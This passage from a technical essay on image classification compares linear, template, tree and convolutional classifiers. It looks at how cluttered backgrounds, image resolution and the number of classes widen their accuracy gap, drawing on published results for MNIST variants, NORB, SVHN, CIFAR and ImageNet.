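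Weights that sum to zero cancel any brightness that all background pixels share. If every background pixel has the same value c, the background contributes c times the sum of the weights, which is 0 whatever c is. But in natural texture, nearby pixels tend to be similar and distant ones tend to differ, as when the left half of a picture shows a white wall and the right half a dark doorway.

To see how much noise is left, we arrange the 100 pixels in a 10 × 10 square and set the correlation between two pixels at distance d to exp(−d²/72), which is 0.99 for direct neighbours and 0.61 for pixels six apart. The next table compares the template of 1s with a template that is +1 in the left half and −1 in the right half.

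| Background | Noise, all weights +1 | Noise, half +1 and half −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pixels | 10σ | 10σ |
| Smooth texture | 82σ | 32σ |
| One brightness for the whole image | 100σ | 0 |

The zero-sum template removes more than half of the noise from smooth texture, but the remaining noise is still three times as large as with independent pixels. If the average scores of two classes are 60σ apart, the threshold is halfway between them, and the noise is normally distributed, the template misclassifies about 0.1% of images with independent noise and 18% with smooth texture.

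A template that alternated between +1 and −1 at every pixel would cancel almost all smooth texture, but also most of a pen stroke several pixels wide, so training has to balance the two effects. The template with the highest signal-to-noise ratio is w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the two classes' average images. It puts less weight on patterns that are common in backgrounds, even when those patterns also help to tell the objects apart.

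Nearest-neighbour classifiers have a similar problem when background pixels share a brightness. If images have 600 background pixels with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two unrelated values averages 1/6, so the background adds about 100 to the squared distance between two images. When the pixels are independent, this amount is nearly the same for every stored image, with a standard deviation below 5, and the ranking of the neighbours changes little. When each image has a single background brightness, the background can add anything from 0 to 600, so the closest stored images are often those with a similar background, whatever object they show.

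### Digits on noise and on photographs

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) changed the backgrounds of MNIST digits while keeping the digits centred. In one dataset, they gave every background pixel an independent random value from black to white. In another, they placed each digit on a random patch from one of 20 photographs, leaving out patches with little texture. They also rotated digits by a random angle of up to a full turn, and combined rotation with photograph patches. Each dataset has 10,000 training images, 2,000 for choosing settings and 50,000 for testing.

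Their main deep model was a deep belief network with three hidden layers. Like an MLP, it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, but it is trained in two stages. First, each layer in turn learns the statistics of its inputs, with the labels added to the input of the last layer. Ordinary training then adjusts all the layers together to reduce classification errors. Stacked autoassociators are trained similarly, except that each layer first learns to reproduce its own input. The team compared these models with kernel support vector machines (SVMs), an ordinary MLP with one hidden layer, and a deep belief network with one hidden layer.

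None of these models is transparent or convolutional. The closest results for a method built from readable steps come from *An Empirical Evaluation of Four Algorithms for Multi-Class Classification* (Li, 2010), which ran boosted decision trees on the same datasets. Boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors. Each tree has 20 leaves, but training can run for 10,000 rounds and add several trees per round. As with a random forest, a person could read any one test but could not follow the whole decision.

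The next table gives test error rates in per cent. Larochelle's team later regenerated the two rotated datasets to fix a mistake in the original images, so those columns use the corrected results that Li lists.

| Model | Plain | Random noise | Photograph patches | Rotated | Rotated, on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | 3.0 | 14.6 | 22.6 | 11.1 | 55.2 |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | 3.7 | 16.6 | 24.0 | 15.4 | 56.4 |
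| MLP, one hidden layer | 4.7 | 20.0 | 27.4 | 18.1 | 62.2 |
| Deep belief network, one layer | 3.9 | 9.8 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 52.2 |
| Stacked autoassociators, three layers | 3.5 | 11.3 | 23.0 | 10.3 | 51.9 |
| Deep belief network, three layers | 3.1 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 10.3 | 47.4 |
| Boosted trees, Li's best version | 3.2 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 44.7 |

On plain digits, the Gaussian SVM and the three-layer deep belief network are about equally accurate. The network leads by 7.9 points when the background is random noise and by 6.3 points when it is a photograph patch, but by just 0.8 points when rotation is the only change. In the original 2007 results, the SVM did slightly better on rotated digits, with an error rate of 10.4% against the network's 12.3%. Larochelle and colleagues suggest that 10,000 examples are enough to cover the possible rotations when nothing else changes. Backgrounds vary in far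 more ways, so no training set of this size could cover them.

On photograph patches, a deep belief network with one hidden layer does as well as one with three, and both are more than 10 points better than the ordinary MLP, so the advantage does not come from depth. Extra layers do help on random noise. The one-layer version's lead over the MLP could come from its extra first stage of training, which the MLP did not have, or from the size of its hidden layer, since the team tried much larger sizes for it than for the MLP.

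In a simpler task from the same paper, clutter raised every model's error rate without opening much of a gap between them. The models had to decide whether a rectangle was taller than it was wide. With a white outline on black, the Gaussian SVM had an error rate of 2.2% and the three-layer deep belief network 2.6%. When photograph patches filled both the rectangle and its surroundings, the error rates rose to 24.0% and 22.5%, about halfway to the 50% expected from guessing. The models had ten times as many training images for this version, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain the increase.

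### Clutter and rotation together

Rotation and photograph patches together raise error rates by much more than the sum of their separate effects. For the Gaussian SVM, rotation alone adds 8.1 points and patches alone add 19.6. If these effects simply added up, the error rate with both would be about 31%, but it is 55.2%. The same calculation gives about 24% for the three-layer deep belief network, which actually reaches 47.4%, and 17% for Li's boosted trees, which actually reach 44.7%.

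This is roughly what we would expect from the template counts for viewing variation, since each combination of angle and background is a new case to cover. The effect of clutter is also hard to state as a single number, because photograph patches lower the SVM's accuracy by about 20 percentage points on centred, upright digits but by 44 on rotated ones.

The original error rates on the combined dataset were much lower, at 32.6% for the Gaussian SVM and 28.5% for the three-layer deep belief network. The stacked autoassociators had oddly similar error rates on rotated digits with patches (24.1%) and on digits with patches alone (23.0%). Larochelle and colleagues noticed this and suggested that the models' sensitivity to their settings might explain it. Their corrected error rate on the combined dataset is 51.9%, so the faulty images were probably a large part of the reason.

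### How much the texture matters

Random noise and photograph patches differ in several ways, including their typical brightness. To isolate the effect of correlation between pixels, Larochelle and colleagues made six more sets of digits, whose backgrounds mixed independent noise with smooth noise. In smooth noise, the correlation fades with distance, as in the 10 × 10 example. The share of smooth noise rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. A final conversion kept each pixel's values evenly spread from black to white, so only the relationship between pixels changed.

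The error rates of the Gaussian SVM, the stacked autoassociators and the deep belief network all rose as the background became more correlated. This fits the noise calculation, although none of the three is a linear classifier. The deep models' advantage over the SVM also shrank, perhaps partly because the team kept the deep models' layer sizes fixed for all six sets. The team acknowledged that harder backgrounds might require larger networks.

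Li's boosted trees were much less sensitive. The best version's error rate was 10.1% with independent noise and 11.7% with the smoothest noise. Each test set had only 2,000 images, so this difference could be partly chance. Li's trees also made slightly fewer errors on photograph patches than on random noise, the reverse of the usual order. On the patches, their error rate was about half that of the deep belief network.

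Thresholds are a likely explanation. The digits are white, according to *Multivariate Variational Autoencoder* (2025), which uses these datasets, so a tree can test whether a pixel is almost pure white. With random noise, only 10% of background pixels are brighter than 0.9, and very bright pixels may be even rarer in photographs. Such a test keeps most of the background from affecting the decision, and it works equally well whether or not neighbouring pixels are similar. A template has no threshold at each pixel, so a grey pixel of value 0.5 always contributes half as much as a white one.

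If this is right, the trees' success depends on a property of these images that ordinary photographs usually lack. An object in a photograph is rarely brighter than everything around it, so a single threshold could rarely remove the background. Li did not test single trees, and neither study included a linear classifier or a convolutional network. The results therefore show that backgrounds can create accuracy differences between models that are similarly accurate on plain digits, but they do not measure the accuracy gap of a transparent classifier.

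### Toys on plain and cluttered backgrounds

*Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (LeCun, Huang and Bottou, 2004) reports linear, nearest-neighbour and convolutional results on the NORB dataset. NORB contains photographs of 50 toys from five categories: four-legged animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. Five toys per category were used for training and the other five for testing, so a classifier had to recognize toys not used in training. Two cameras side by side photographed each toy from many directions and under six lighting conditions.

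The team tried to leave shape as the only useful clue. They painted all the toys the same green and converted the photographs to grey. They also rescaled the toys, because most airplanes were larger than most human figures, and a classifier could have used size alone to tell them apart. A program then cut out each toy with its shadow and placed it on a new background of 96 × 96 pixels.

There are four versions of the dataset:

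- **Plain:** the toy is centred on a uniform background.
- **Jittered:** the background stays uniform, but the toy shifts by up to 3 pixels, turns by up to 5° and changes slightly in size, brightness and contrast.
- **Textured:** jittered toys appear on natural background images.
- **Cluttered:** the backgrounds are more complex, and another toy appears near the edge of the image, sometimes covering part of the central one.

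The textured and cluttered versions also have a sixth label, for images with no toy at the centre. The next table gives the error rates from the 2004 paper. All were measured on images from both cameras except the SVM's, which was measured on single images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels.

| Version | Linear (%) | Nearest neighbour (%) | SVM, Gaussian kernel (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
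| Plain | 30.2 | 18.4 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Jittered | 30.6 | Not tested | Not tested | 7.1 |
| Textured | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 10.6 |
| Cluttered | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 16.7 |

Even on a plain background, the linear classifier is 23.6 points behind the convolutional network, because the toys vary in pose, lighting and shape. The jitter barely changes this gap. The toys already look so different from each viewing direction that a further shift of 3 pixels adds little difficulty, at least when the training images include shifted toys. The shift matters more without them. When LeCun and colleagues trained SVMs on centred toys and tested them on jittered ones, the error rate rose from about 14% to 34% with 48 × 48 pixel images and from about 13% to 48% with principal components.

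The team was surprised that nearest-neighbour classification, which compares images pixel by pixel, worked at all. They warned that the plain version of the dataset is unrealistically favourable to template methods because the backgrounds are uniform, the toys are perfectly centred, and the six lighting conditions are identical in the training and test images.

Most of the cluttered column is empty because in 2004 it was impractical to run a nearest-neighbour search or train an SVM on 291,600 training images with 18,432 values each. *Deep Learning*, a set of slides by LeCun (2008), includes a later SVM result. The SVM's error rate was 11.6% on the plain toys and 43.3% on the larger set, while the convolutional network's was 6.0% and 7.8%. The 7.8% matches the figure for the cluttered version on NYU's *NORB* page.

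The SVM's gap grows from 5.6 to 35.5 percentage points, or from 0.72 to 2.20 in log-odds. That increase is much larger than in the digit experiments, where the best deep network was not convolutional. But the cluttered version also adds jitter, a sixth label and twelve times as many training images. Jitter had little effect on the linear classifier and the convolutional network, so the backgrounds and extra toys probably account for most of the change, although there is no SVM result on the jittered toys to confirm this.

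A small trial by Larochelle and colleagues suggests that convolution matters more here than depth. They reduced NORB images to 54 × 54 pixels and trained the largest deep models that fit in memory, which were still small for the task. The deep belief network scored 51.6% and the stacked autoassociators 48.0%, compared with 43.6% for the Gaussian SVM and 43.2% for the MLP. These are presumably error rates, since the SVM figure is close to the one in LeCun's slides. If so, the deep models, which had no convolution, did worse than the shallow ones.

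Clutter also affects convolutional networks, especially with a single camera. In 2004, the convolutional network's error rate on cluttered toys was 16.7% with two cameras and 39.9% with one. The later results on NYU's page are 7.8% and 20.8%. A nearby object appears at slightly different positions in the two cameras' images, which helps to locate the toy's outline. An ordinary photograph lacks this information, so the two-camera figures overstate how well the reference model would handle clutter in ordinary photographs.

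Many of the convolutional network's mistakes were failures to detect the toy. In the 2004 test with two cameras, it labelled between 7% and 14% of the toys in each category as background. The only more common confusion was between cars and trucks, with 20% of cars labelled as trucks.

### The same ten digits in the street

SVHN has the same ten labels as MNIST, but its digits appear in street photographs. The linear classifier's gap is 72.6 points on SVHN and 7.5 points on MNIST. SVHN images are only four pixels wider and taller, so neither the number of classes nor image size can explain much of the difference.

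Clutter explains part of the accuracy gap, but some of it is easy to avoid. In an SVHN image, the digit to be recognized is at the centre and the neighbouring digits are usually at the sides, so a template could have weights near zero at the sides with little loss. Texture and shadows around the strokes, or inside the loop of a 0, are harder to avoid because the template needs those pixels to tell the digits apart.

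The contrast between digit and background causes a separate difficulty. MNIST digits are always bright on a dark background, but house numbers can be light on dark or dark on light. Reversing the contrast replaces each pixel value x with 1 − x, which changes a template's score from w·x to W − w·x, where W is the sum of the template's weights. The two scores average W/2, whatever digit the image shows.

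If every digit appeared equally often in both forms, all ten digits would therefore have the same average score under any template. No template could then put every image of one digit above a threshold and every image of another below it, by the same argument as for the five-pixel ring. This holds even when the digits are perfectly centred on uniform backgrounds. Making the weights sum to zero cancels uniform brightness but does not solve the problem, because the reversed digit then gets exactly the opposite score.

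Real street numbers are not evenly split between light-on-dark and dark-on-light digits, so a template can still be of some use. The linear classifier beats chance on SVHN, though it cannot fit even its training images. House numbers also differ from MNIST digits in typeface, colour, blur, lighting and slant. The 65-point difference between the MNIST and SVHN gaps reflects all of these as well as clutter and reversed contrast. Placing MNIST digits on photograph patches comes closer to isolating the effect of the background, but those images have no reversed digits or blur.

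### Backgrounds that reveal the class

These experiments used randomly chosen backgrounds, but in ordinary photographs the background often depends on the class. Ships are usually on water and deer among trees. Such a background carries information about the label that a simple classifier can use, so it is not strictly clutter.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each photograph has a uniform background, with brightness averaging 0.6 behind ships and 0.4 behind deer and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. A template with a weight of 1 on each of 100 background pixels then gives ships an average score of 60 and deer an average of 40, with a standard deviation of 20. A threshold of 50 is half a standard deviation from each average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the classifier is 69% accurate using only background pixels.

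The same template was the worst choice when background brightness was unrelated to the class, because it added up all the shared variation. A zero-sum template would remove that variation, but here brightness is the only clue to the class, so accuracy would fall to chance. If the red, green and blue levels each provided an independent clue of the same strength, accuracy would rise to 81%. Real colour levels tend to rise and fall together, so the gain would be smaller.

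Some evidence suggests that real datasets contain such clues. Alain and Bengio's ImageNet classifier did better than chance using only the average colour of each photograph, though the object itself contributes to that average, so the background may not explain the whole result. Backgrounds also often differ between classes in Caltech-101, where the V1-like classifier did well. Sky, water and grass probably contribute to the linear classifier's 41% on CIFAR-10, but its overall accuracy doesn't show how much.

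Backgrounds that hint at an object's class can make the accuracy gap look smaller than the difference in the models' ability to recognize objects. For example, a linear classifier might score 30% from the objects alone and a convolutional network 90%. If the backgrounds raise these scores to 42% and 93%, the gap falls from 60 points to 51. The linear classifier gains more because the network already recognizes most of the objects without the backgrounds. On new photographs with unusual backgrounds, the linear classifier would lose the 12 points it gained. A network that relied on backgrounds would also lose accuracy, possibly more than it had gained.

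Whether a classifier should rely on the background depends on how people will use it. For a fixed camera above a harbour, where ships are always on water, the background is reliable evidence, but it is misleading for a classifier that must also recognize a ship in dry dock. Testing each object on backgrounds from other classes can show whether a classifier uses the object or the background, which test images with the usual backgrounds cannot show.

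Transparency makes it easier to check whether a linear classifier relies on the background, because its score is a sum over pixels. In a photo of a ship at sea, a person can outline the ship and add up the contributions inside and outside the outline separately. If the pixels outside account for most of the lead over the second-best class, the label depends mainly on the background. The calculation is exact and takes no extra training. In a logic-gate network, a single gate may combine a pixel from the ship with one from the sea, so the score cannot be divided cleanly between them.

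## Image resolution

Large photographs have far more pixels than MNIST digits, but "higher resolution" can mean more detail as well as more pixels. Enlarging a 32 × 32 photograph of a cat to 224 × 224 gives it 49 times as many pixels but no new detail. Photographing the same cat with a better camera adds detail, such as whiskers and the texture of the fur. Datasets of large images also tend to show more varied scenes, and shrinking the images doesn't remove that variety.

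### Counting the weights

The table lists the number of weights in a linear classifier, excluding biases. The last column is the number of training images divided by the number of weights in one template.

| Dataset | Values per image | Classes | Weights | Training images per template weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | 7,840 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 30,720 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 307,200 | 16 |
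| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 200 | 2,457,600 | 8 |
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,000 | 768,000 | 1,668 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,000 | 3,072,000 | 417 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1,000 | 150,528,000 | 9 |

The classifier for full-size ImageNet has 19,200 times as many weights as the one for MNIST. The extra classes multiply the count by 100, the extra pixels by 64 and colour by 3.

The number of weights doesn't predict difficulty well. An ImageNet photograph at 16 × 16 pixels has slightly fewer values than an MNIST digit, but even good convolutional networks misclassify most photographs at that size. The number of weights has more effect on how easily a template can memorize its training images.

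### How many images a template can separate

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, studied how many randomly labelled points a linear rule can separate. Suppose there are p images with N values each, and each image gets one of two labels. There are 2ᵖ ways to assign the labels. As Orhan (2014) explains in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a template can reproduce this many of them without error:

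C(p, N) = 2 × [B(0) + B(1) + … + B(N − 1)],

where B(k) is the number of ways to choose k items from p − 1. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

The proof adds one point at a time. If a boundary that produces a given labelling of the first p points can also pass through the new point, a tiny tilt puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one free weight, so C(p, N − 1) labellings extend in two ways. Therefore C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and applying this rule repeatedly gives the formula.

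A bias counts as one more weight. For example, an image of two black-or-white pixels has four possible versions, and a template for it has two weights and a bias. By the formula, such templates can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. No template can produce the other two, XOR and its negation.

A template can fit every labelling of the images if there are no more images than weights, and exactly half of the labellings if there are twice as many images as weights. When there are many weights, the share falls to almost zero soon above that ratio, which is why Cover put the capacity of a linear rule at two points per weight.

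Chrabaszcz and colleagues count between 732 and 1,300 training images in each ImageNet class, so two classes together have at most 2,600. The next table applies the formula to pairs of classes.

| Two classes from | Training images | Values per image | Can a template fit random labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | About 12,000 | 784 | Almost never |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 3,072 | Almost never |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 3,072 | Always |
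| ImageNet, 16 × 16 | Up to 2,600 | 768 | Almost never |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | Up to 2,600 | 3,072 | Always |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Up to 2,600 | 150,528 | Always |

For two ImageNet classes at 224 × 224 pixels, some template labels every training image correctly, provided the images are in general position. This would also be true if the labels were random, in which case no classifier could predict the labels of new images better than chance. Perfect training accuracy here is therefore no evidence of high test accuracy.

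Many templates fit the 2,600 images but classify new ones differently. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if one error-free boundary puts it in the first class and another in the second. With fewer images than weights, every new image in general position is ambiguous, so its label depends on which template the training method finds. That template could still classify new images well because images of one class tend to resemble each other, but Cover's analysis deliberately leaves out this similarity.

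By contrast, the separability of most pairs of MNIST digits is a real finding. Even the smallest pair in the counts Hajnal lists has 11,263 training images, and if the labels were random, the chance that a template could separate that many would be below 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰.

### Enlarging an image

Extra pixels make no difference to a template if they add no detail. When a program enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block, the four weights in a block all multiply the same value, so a single weight equal to their sum would have the same effect on the original image. Every template for the enlarged image therefore has an equivalent for the small one. Photographs enlarged from 16 × 16 to 224 × 224 pixels are also not in general position, so Cover's guarantee for 2,600 images does not apply to them.

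Copying pixels does not help the other simple classifiers either. A decision tree gets four identical copies of each pixel to test. For nearest neighbours, every squared distance becomes four times as large, so their order stays the same.

Convolutional networks, by contrast, can gain a lot from enlargement. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs at their original size and two enlarged sizes. The gap below is calculated from the linear classifier's accuracy of 41.0%, which enlargement should not change.

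| Size of the CIFAR-10 image | ResNet-18 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 84.6 | 43.6 |
| 224 × 224 | 92.8 | 51.8 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 86.8 | 45.8 |

Enlarging the images to 224 × 224 widens the gap by eight points without adding any information. Richter and colleagues used a version of ResNet-18 designed for ImageNet photographs of about that size. The last third of its layers barely improved the result on the original images, while the first half contributed little on the largest ones. When the team placed the small photographs on a black canvas of 160 × 160 pixels, the layers behaved much as they did at 32 × 32, so object size mattered more than canvas size.

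A network designed for small images does not need them enlarged. The ResNet-18 in *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, which was also trained for longer, scored 95.4% at 32 × 32 pixels.

### Shrinking the test images

The same 2022 paper trained its classifiers on full-size images and tested them on images that had been shrunk to half or a quarter of their original width and height, then enlarged to fit the classifier.

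| Dataset | Classifier | Full size (%) | Half size (%) | Quarter size (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear | 91.5 | 91.0 | 78.4 |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 98.5 | 97.1 | 60.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear | 83.8 | 80.2 | 72.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-5 | 87.7 | 85.3 | 72.3 |
| SVHN | Linear | 24.7 | 24.4 | 23.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 41.0 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
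| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.4 | 27.7 | 20.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the linear classifier loses less than one percentage point of accuracy when the photographs shrink to 8 × 8 pixels. Even at 4 × 4 pixels, with 48 values per image, it scores 35.6%. It seems to rely on broad patches of colour and brightness and hardly use finer detail.

The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 are much harder to interpret because the network had never trained on blurred photographs, so its 27.7% accuracy does not show how well a network trained at 16 × 16 pixels would do. On ImageNet, ResNeXt-101's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 22.9% when its test photographs were shrunk to 32 pixels along the shorter side. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues reached 59.0% with a network trained on 32 × 32 photographs.

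This problem does not affect the linear result in the same way. Any template that works on a blurred and enlarged image has an equivalent for the small image, so a template for 8 × 8 photographs can reach about 40%. No published study seems to have trained a linear classifier on raw pixels, or a decision tree, separately at several sizes of the same dataset.

### The same photographs at several sizes

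Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained separate networks at each image size, using the same ImageNet photographs and all 1,000 classes. They usually used larger networks for larger images, so the table also compares networks with about 0.4 million parameters.

| Image size | Accuracy, about 0.4 million parameters (%) | Best accuracy (%) | Parameters of the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 23.0 | 40.1 | 8.9 million |
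| 32 × 32 | 32.0 | 59.0 | 37.1 million |
| 64 × 64 | 37.7 | 67.7 | 37.6 million |

At a fixed number of parameters, accuracy rises by 9 points from 16 to 32 pixels and by 5.7 from 32 to 64. This comparison still favors larger images, because their networks have more layers and do more computation. The accuracy lost by shrinking images also varies widely between classes. At 32 × 32 pixels, one network's top five predictions included the right label for every trolleybus but only 26% of plastic bags.

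The best network at 32 × 32 pixels was about as accurate as AlexNet had been on full-size photographs, which had roughly 50 times as many pixels. Five years of progress in network design and training made up for the lost detail.

Newer networks lose even less accuracy. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) varied the photograph size and patch size for networks that cut a photograph into square patches and process them as a sequence. Photographs 64, 128 and 224 pixels wide, cut into patches 4, 8 and 16 pixels wide, give 256, 256 and 196 patches respectively, so the sequence length stays roughly constant across this comparison.

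| Photograph size | 16-pixel patches (%) | About 200 to 250 patches (%) | Single-pixel patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| 128 × 128 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 82.4 |
| 224 × 224 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 84.6 |

Increasing image size from 64 to 224 pixels raises accuracy by 13.4 points with 16-pixel patches, but by only 2.6 points when the number of patches is kept similar. Most of the apparent benefit of resolution therefore comes from giving the network more patches. With single-pixel patches, the gain is just 3.7 points, even though the largest photographs also have the longest sequences.

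Two other experiments separate the effect of pixel count from that of detail. Richter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and it reached 28% of its accuracy at 224 × 224. When they enlarged the shrunken photographs back to 224 × 224 before training, it reached 72%, although enlarging them did not restore the lost detail. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) reports that the accuracy of CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, rose from 47.1% at 128 pixels to 56.5% at 224. A version that kept the first layers' output at a fixed size gained much less from larger images, so the paper attributes most of the improvement to the larger grids inside the network.

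### Whether resolution drives the gap

Shrinking photographs to the size of a digit still leaves a large accuracy gap, which suggests that pixel count is not the main cause. SVHN is a good test because it has the same ten labels as MNIST. At 16 × 16 pixels, its colour images have 768 values, slightly fewer than an MNIST digit. The linear classifier is 71.8 points behind ResNet-18 on these images, compared with 7 points behind LeNet-5 on MNIST in the same study.

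Shrinking ImageNet's images removes details such as whiskers and fur, but a cat can still appear in any pose, at any position and in front of any background, so the images still don't resemble MNIST's. ImageNet's 1,000 classes complicate this comparison, and logic-gate networks also perform poorly on them at 32 × 32 pixels. But the linear classifier also does badly on CIFAR-10, which has photographs of the same size and only ten classes.

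Low resolution can shrink the gap in percentage points by lowering the reference model's accuracy. The best network from Chrabaszcz and colleagues is 40% accurate on 16 × 16 ImageNet photographs and 68% accurate at 64 × 64, so the gap measured against it cannot exceed 40 and 68 points respectively. If a linear classifier gains as little from detail on ImageNet as it does on CIFAR-10, the gap widens with resolution because only the convolutional network improves.

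*Machine Learning Method for Functional Assessment of Retinal Models* (Papadopoulos, Melanitis et al., 2021) offers weaker evidence. Papadopoulos and colleagues fed images to a model of a mouse's retina and trained MLPs, a kernel support vector machine and a random forest on the simulated responses of 60 nerve cells. The best classifiers scored over 80% on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only about 40% on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The researchers concluded that resolution was not a crucial factor and pointed to the centred objects and dark backgrounds of the two easier datasets.

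The comparison between CIFAR-10 and Imagenette hardly tests resolution, because the team converted both datasets to greyscale and resized every image to 50 × 50 pixels. The classifiers also received simulated nerve responses instead of pixels, so their accuracy partly depends on what the retinal model discards. The team made altered copies of the images before dividing them at random into training and test sets, so copies of the same photograph could end up in both, which may have raised the scores.

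### What a convolutional network gains from extra pixels

Fine detail helps a template only if it appears at the same pixels in every image. Suppose a row of eight pixels shows thin stripes, 10101010, and the classifier has to tell them apart from plain grey, where every pixel is 0.5. Moving the stripes by one pixel gives 01010101. The two striped rows average to the grey row, so any template scores grey halfway between them, and no threshold can put both striped rows on one side and grey on the other.

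A convolutional network can tell the striped rows from the grey one with one small filter that subtracts each pixel from its left neighbour. If the network keeps the largest result along the row, both striped rows score 1 and grey scores 0. Halving the resolution merges each pair of pixels into one grey pixel. This removes the stripes, which the network could use but the template could not.

Larger images also provide more data for training each filter weight. A 3 × 3 filter has 900 possible positions in a 32 × 32 image and 49,284 in a 224 × 224 image, and training adjusts the same few weights using all of them. A template has a separate weight for each position, so each weight still gets only one pixel value per image.

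A position-bound model may therefore need more training images as the pixel count grows. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) illustrates this with images that are blank except for one pixel, which is either +1 or −1. The label is the sign of that pixel. A template with a weight of 1 at every position would classify every image correctly, but ordinary training has trouble finding it. A linear classifier or MLP can only guess when the signal appears at a position where no training image had it. With half as many training images as pixels (512 for grey 32 × 32 images and 25,088 for grey 224 × 224 images), at least half the positions never hold the signal during training, so the expected error rate is at least 25%. A convolutional network can learn the rule from a few examples and apply it at every position.

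They also construct a task in which the number of images an MLP needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of input values, while a convolutional network needs only a constant number. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so some of what a model learns about one position also applies to the positions around it. Extra pixels therefore probably increase the number of images needed by much less than in these examples.

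## The number of classes

MNIST has ten classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The number of classes cannot explain the largest increases in the accuracy gap, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN also have ten, and the V1-like classifier failed on rendered images from only two classes. But extra classes could widen an existing gap, since the correct class has to outscore all the others.

### Outscoring every rival

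When a classifier scores a photograph of a car, let u be the probability that "car" scores higher than one rival class picked at random. With K classes, if the K − 1 rivals are picked independently at random, "car" outscores all of them with probability uᴷ⁻¹. Some photographs are harder than others, so u varies, and the expected accuracy is the average of uᴷ⁻¹ over all photographs. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) proves an equivalent formula. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) credits the idea to Kay and colleagues, who in 2008 worked on identifying what a person was looking at from a brain scan.

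The next table compares two classifiers, each with the same u for every image.

| Classes | u = 0.99 (%) | u = 0.9999 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 99.99 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 91.4 | 99.9 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 37.0 | 99.0 | 62.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 90.5 | 90.5 |

With two classes, the classifiers are almost equally accurate. With 1,000, the one with u = 0.99 is almost always wrong, while the other is still right nine times in ten. The first fails because about ten of the 999 wrong classes score higher than the right one on a typical image, and a single one is enough to cause a mistake.

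### When some images are harder than others

An accuracy of 0.004% is well below the 0.1% that random guessing would achieve, so a constant u is unrealistic. When a classifier guesses at random, the right class is equally likely to rank anywhere among its rivals, so u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average of uᴷ⁻¹ is 1/K.

Accuracy falls more slowly when u varies between images. The next table shows three classifiers whose average u is 0.99. The first has the same u for every image. In the second, u varies smoothly. The share of images with u below x is x⁹⁹, so u is above 0.993 for half the images and below 0.977 for a tenth. The third never makes a mistake on 90% of the images and has a u of 0.9 on the rest.

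| Classes | Same u (%) | Smooth spread (%) | One image in ten is hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 93.9 |
| 100 | 37.0 | 50.0 | 90.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 9.0 | 90.0 |

All three are 99% accurate with two classes, but with 1,000 classes their accuracies range from almost 0% to 90%. Accuracy on a few classes is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on many unless we also know how u varies.

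For the smooth spread, the formula simplifies to 99 / (98 + K), so the odds of a correct answer are 99 to K − 1. A better classifier has a larger number in place of 99 but the same K − 1. Adding classes therefore divides both classifiers' odds by the same factor and leaves the difference in log-odds unchanged, even though the gap in percentage points can change a lot.

As an illustration, suppose someone extended MNIST with new characters that were as easy to tell apart as the digits and had as many training images each. If u had a smooth spread for both the linear classifier and LeNet 5, their published MNIST accuracies would lead to these results:

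| Classes | Linear (%) | LeNet 5 (%) | Gap (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.6 | 99.1 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 | 49.8 | 40.9 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 |

In this example, increasing the number of classes could by itself widen a small gap to about 40 points. As more classes are added, the gap shrinks again because both classifiers become wrong nearly all the time.

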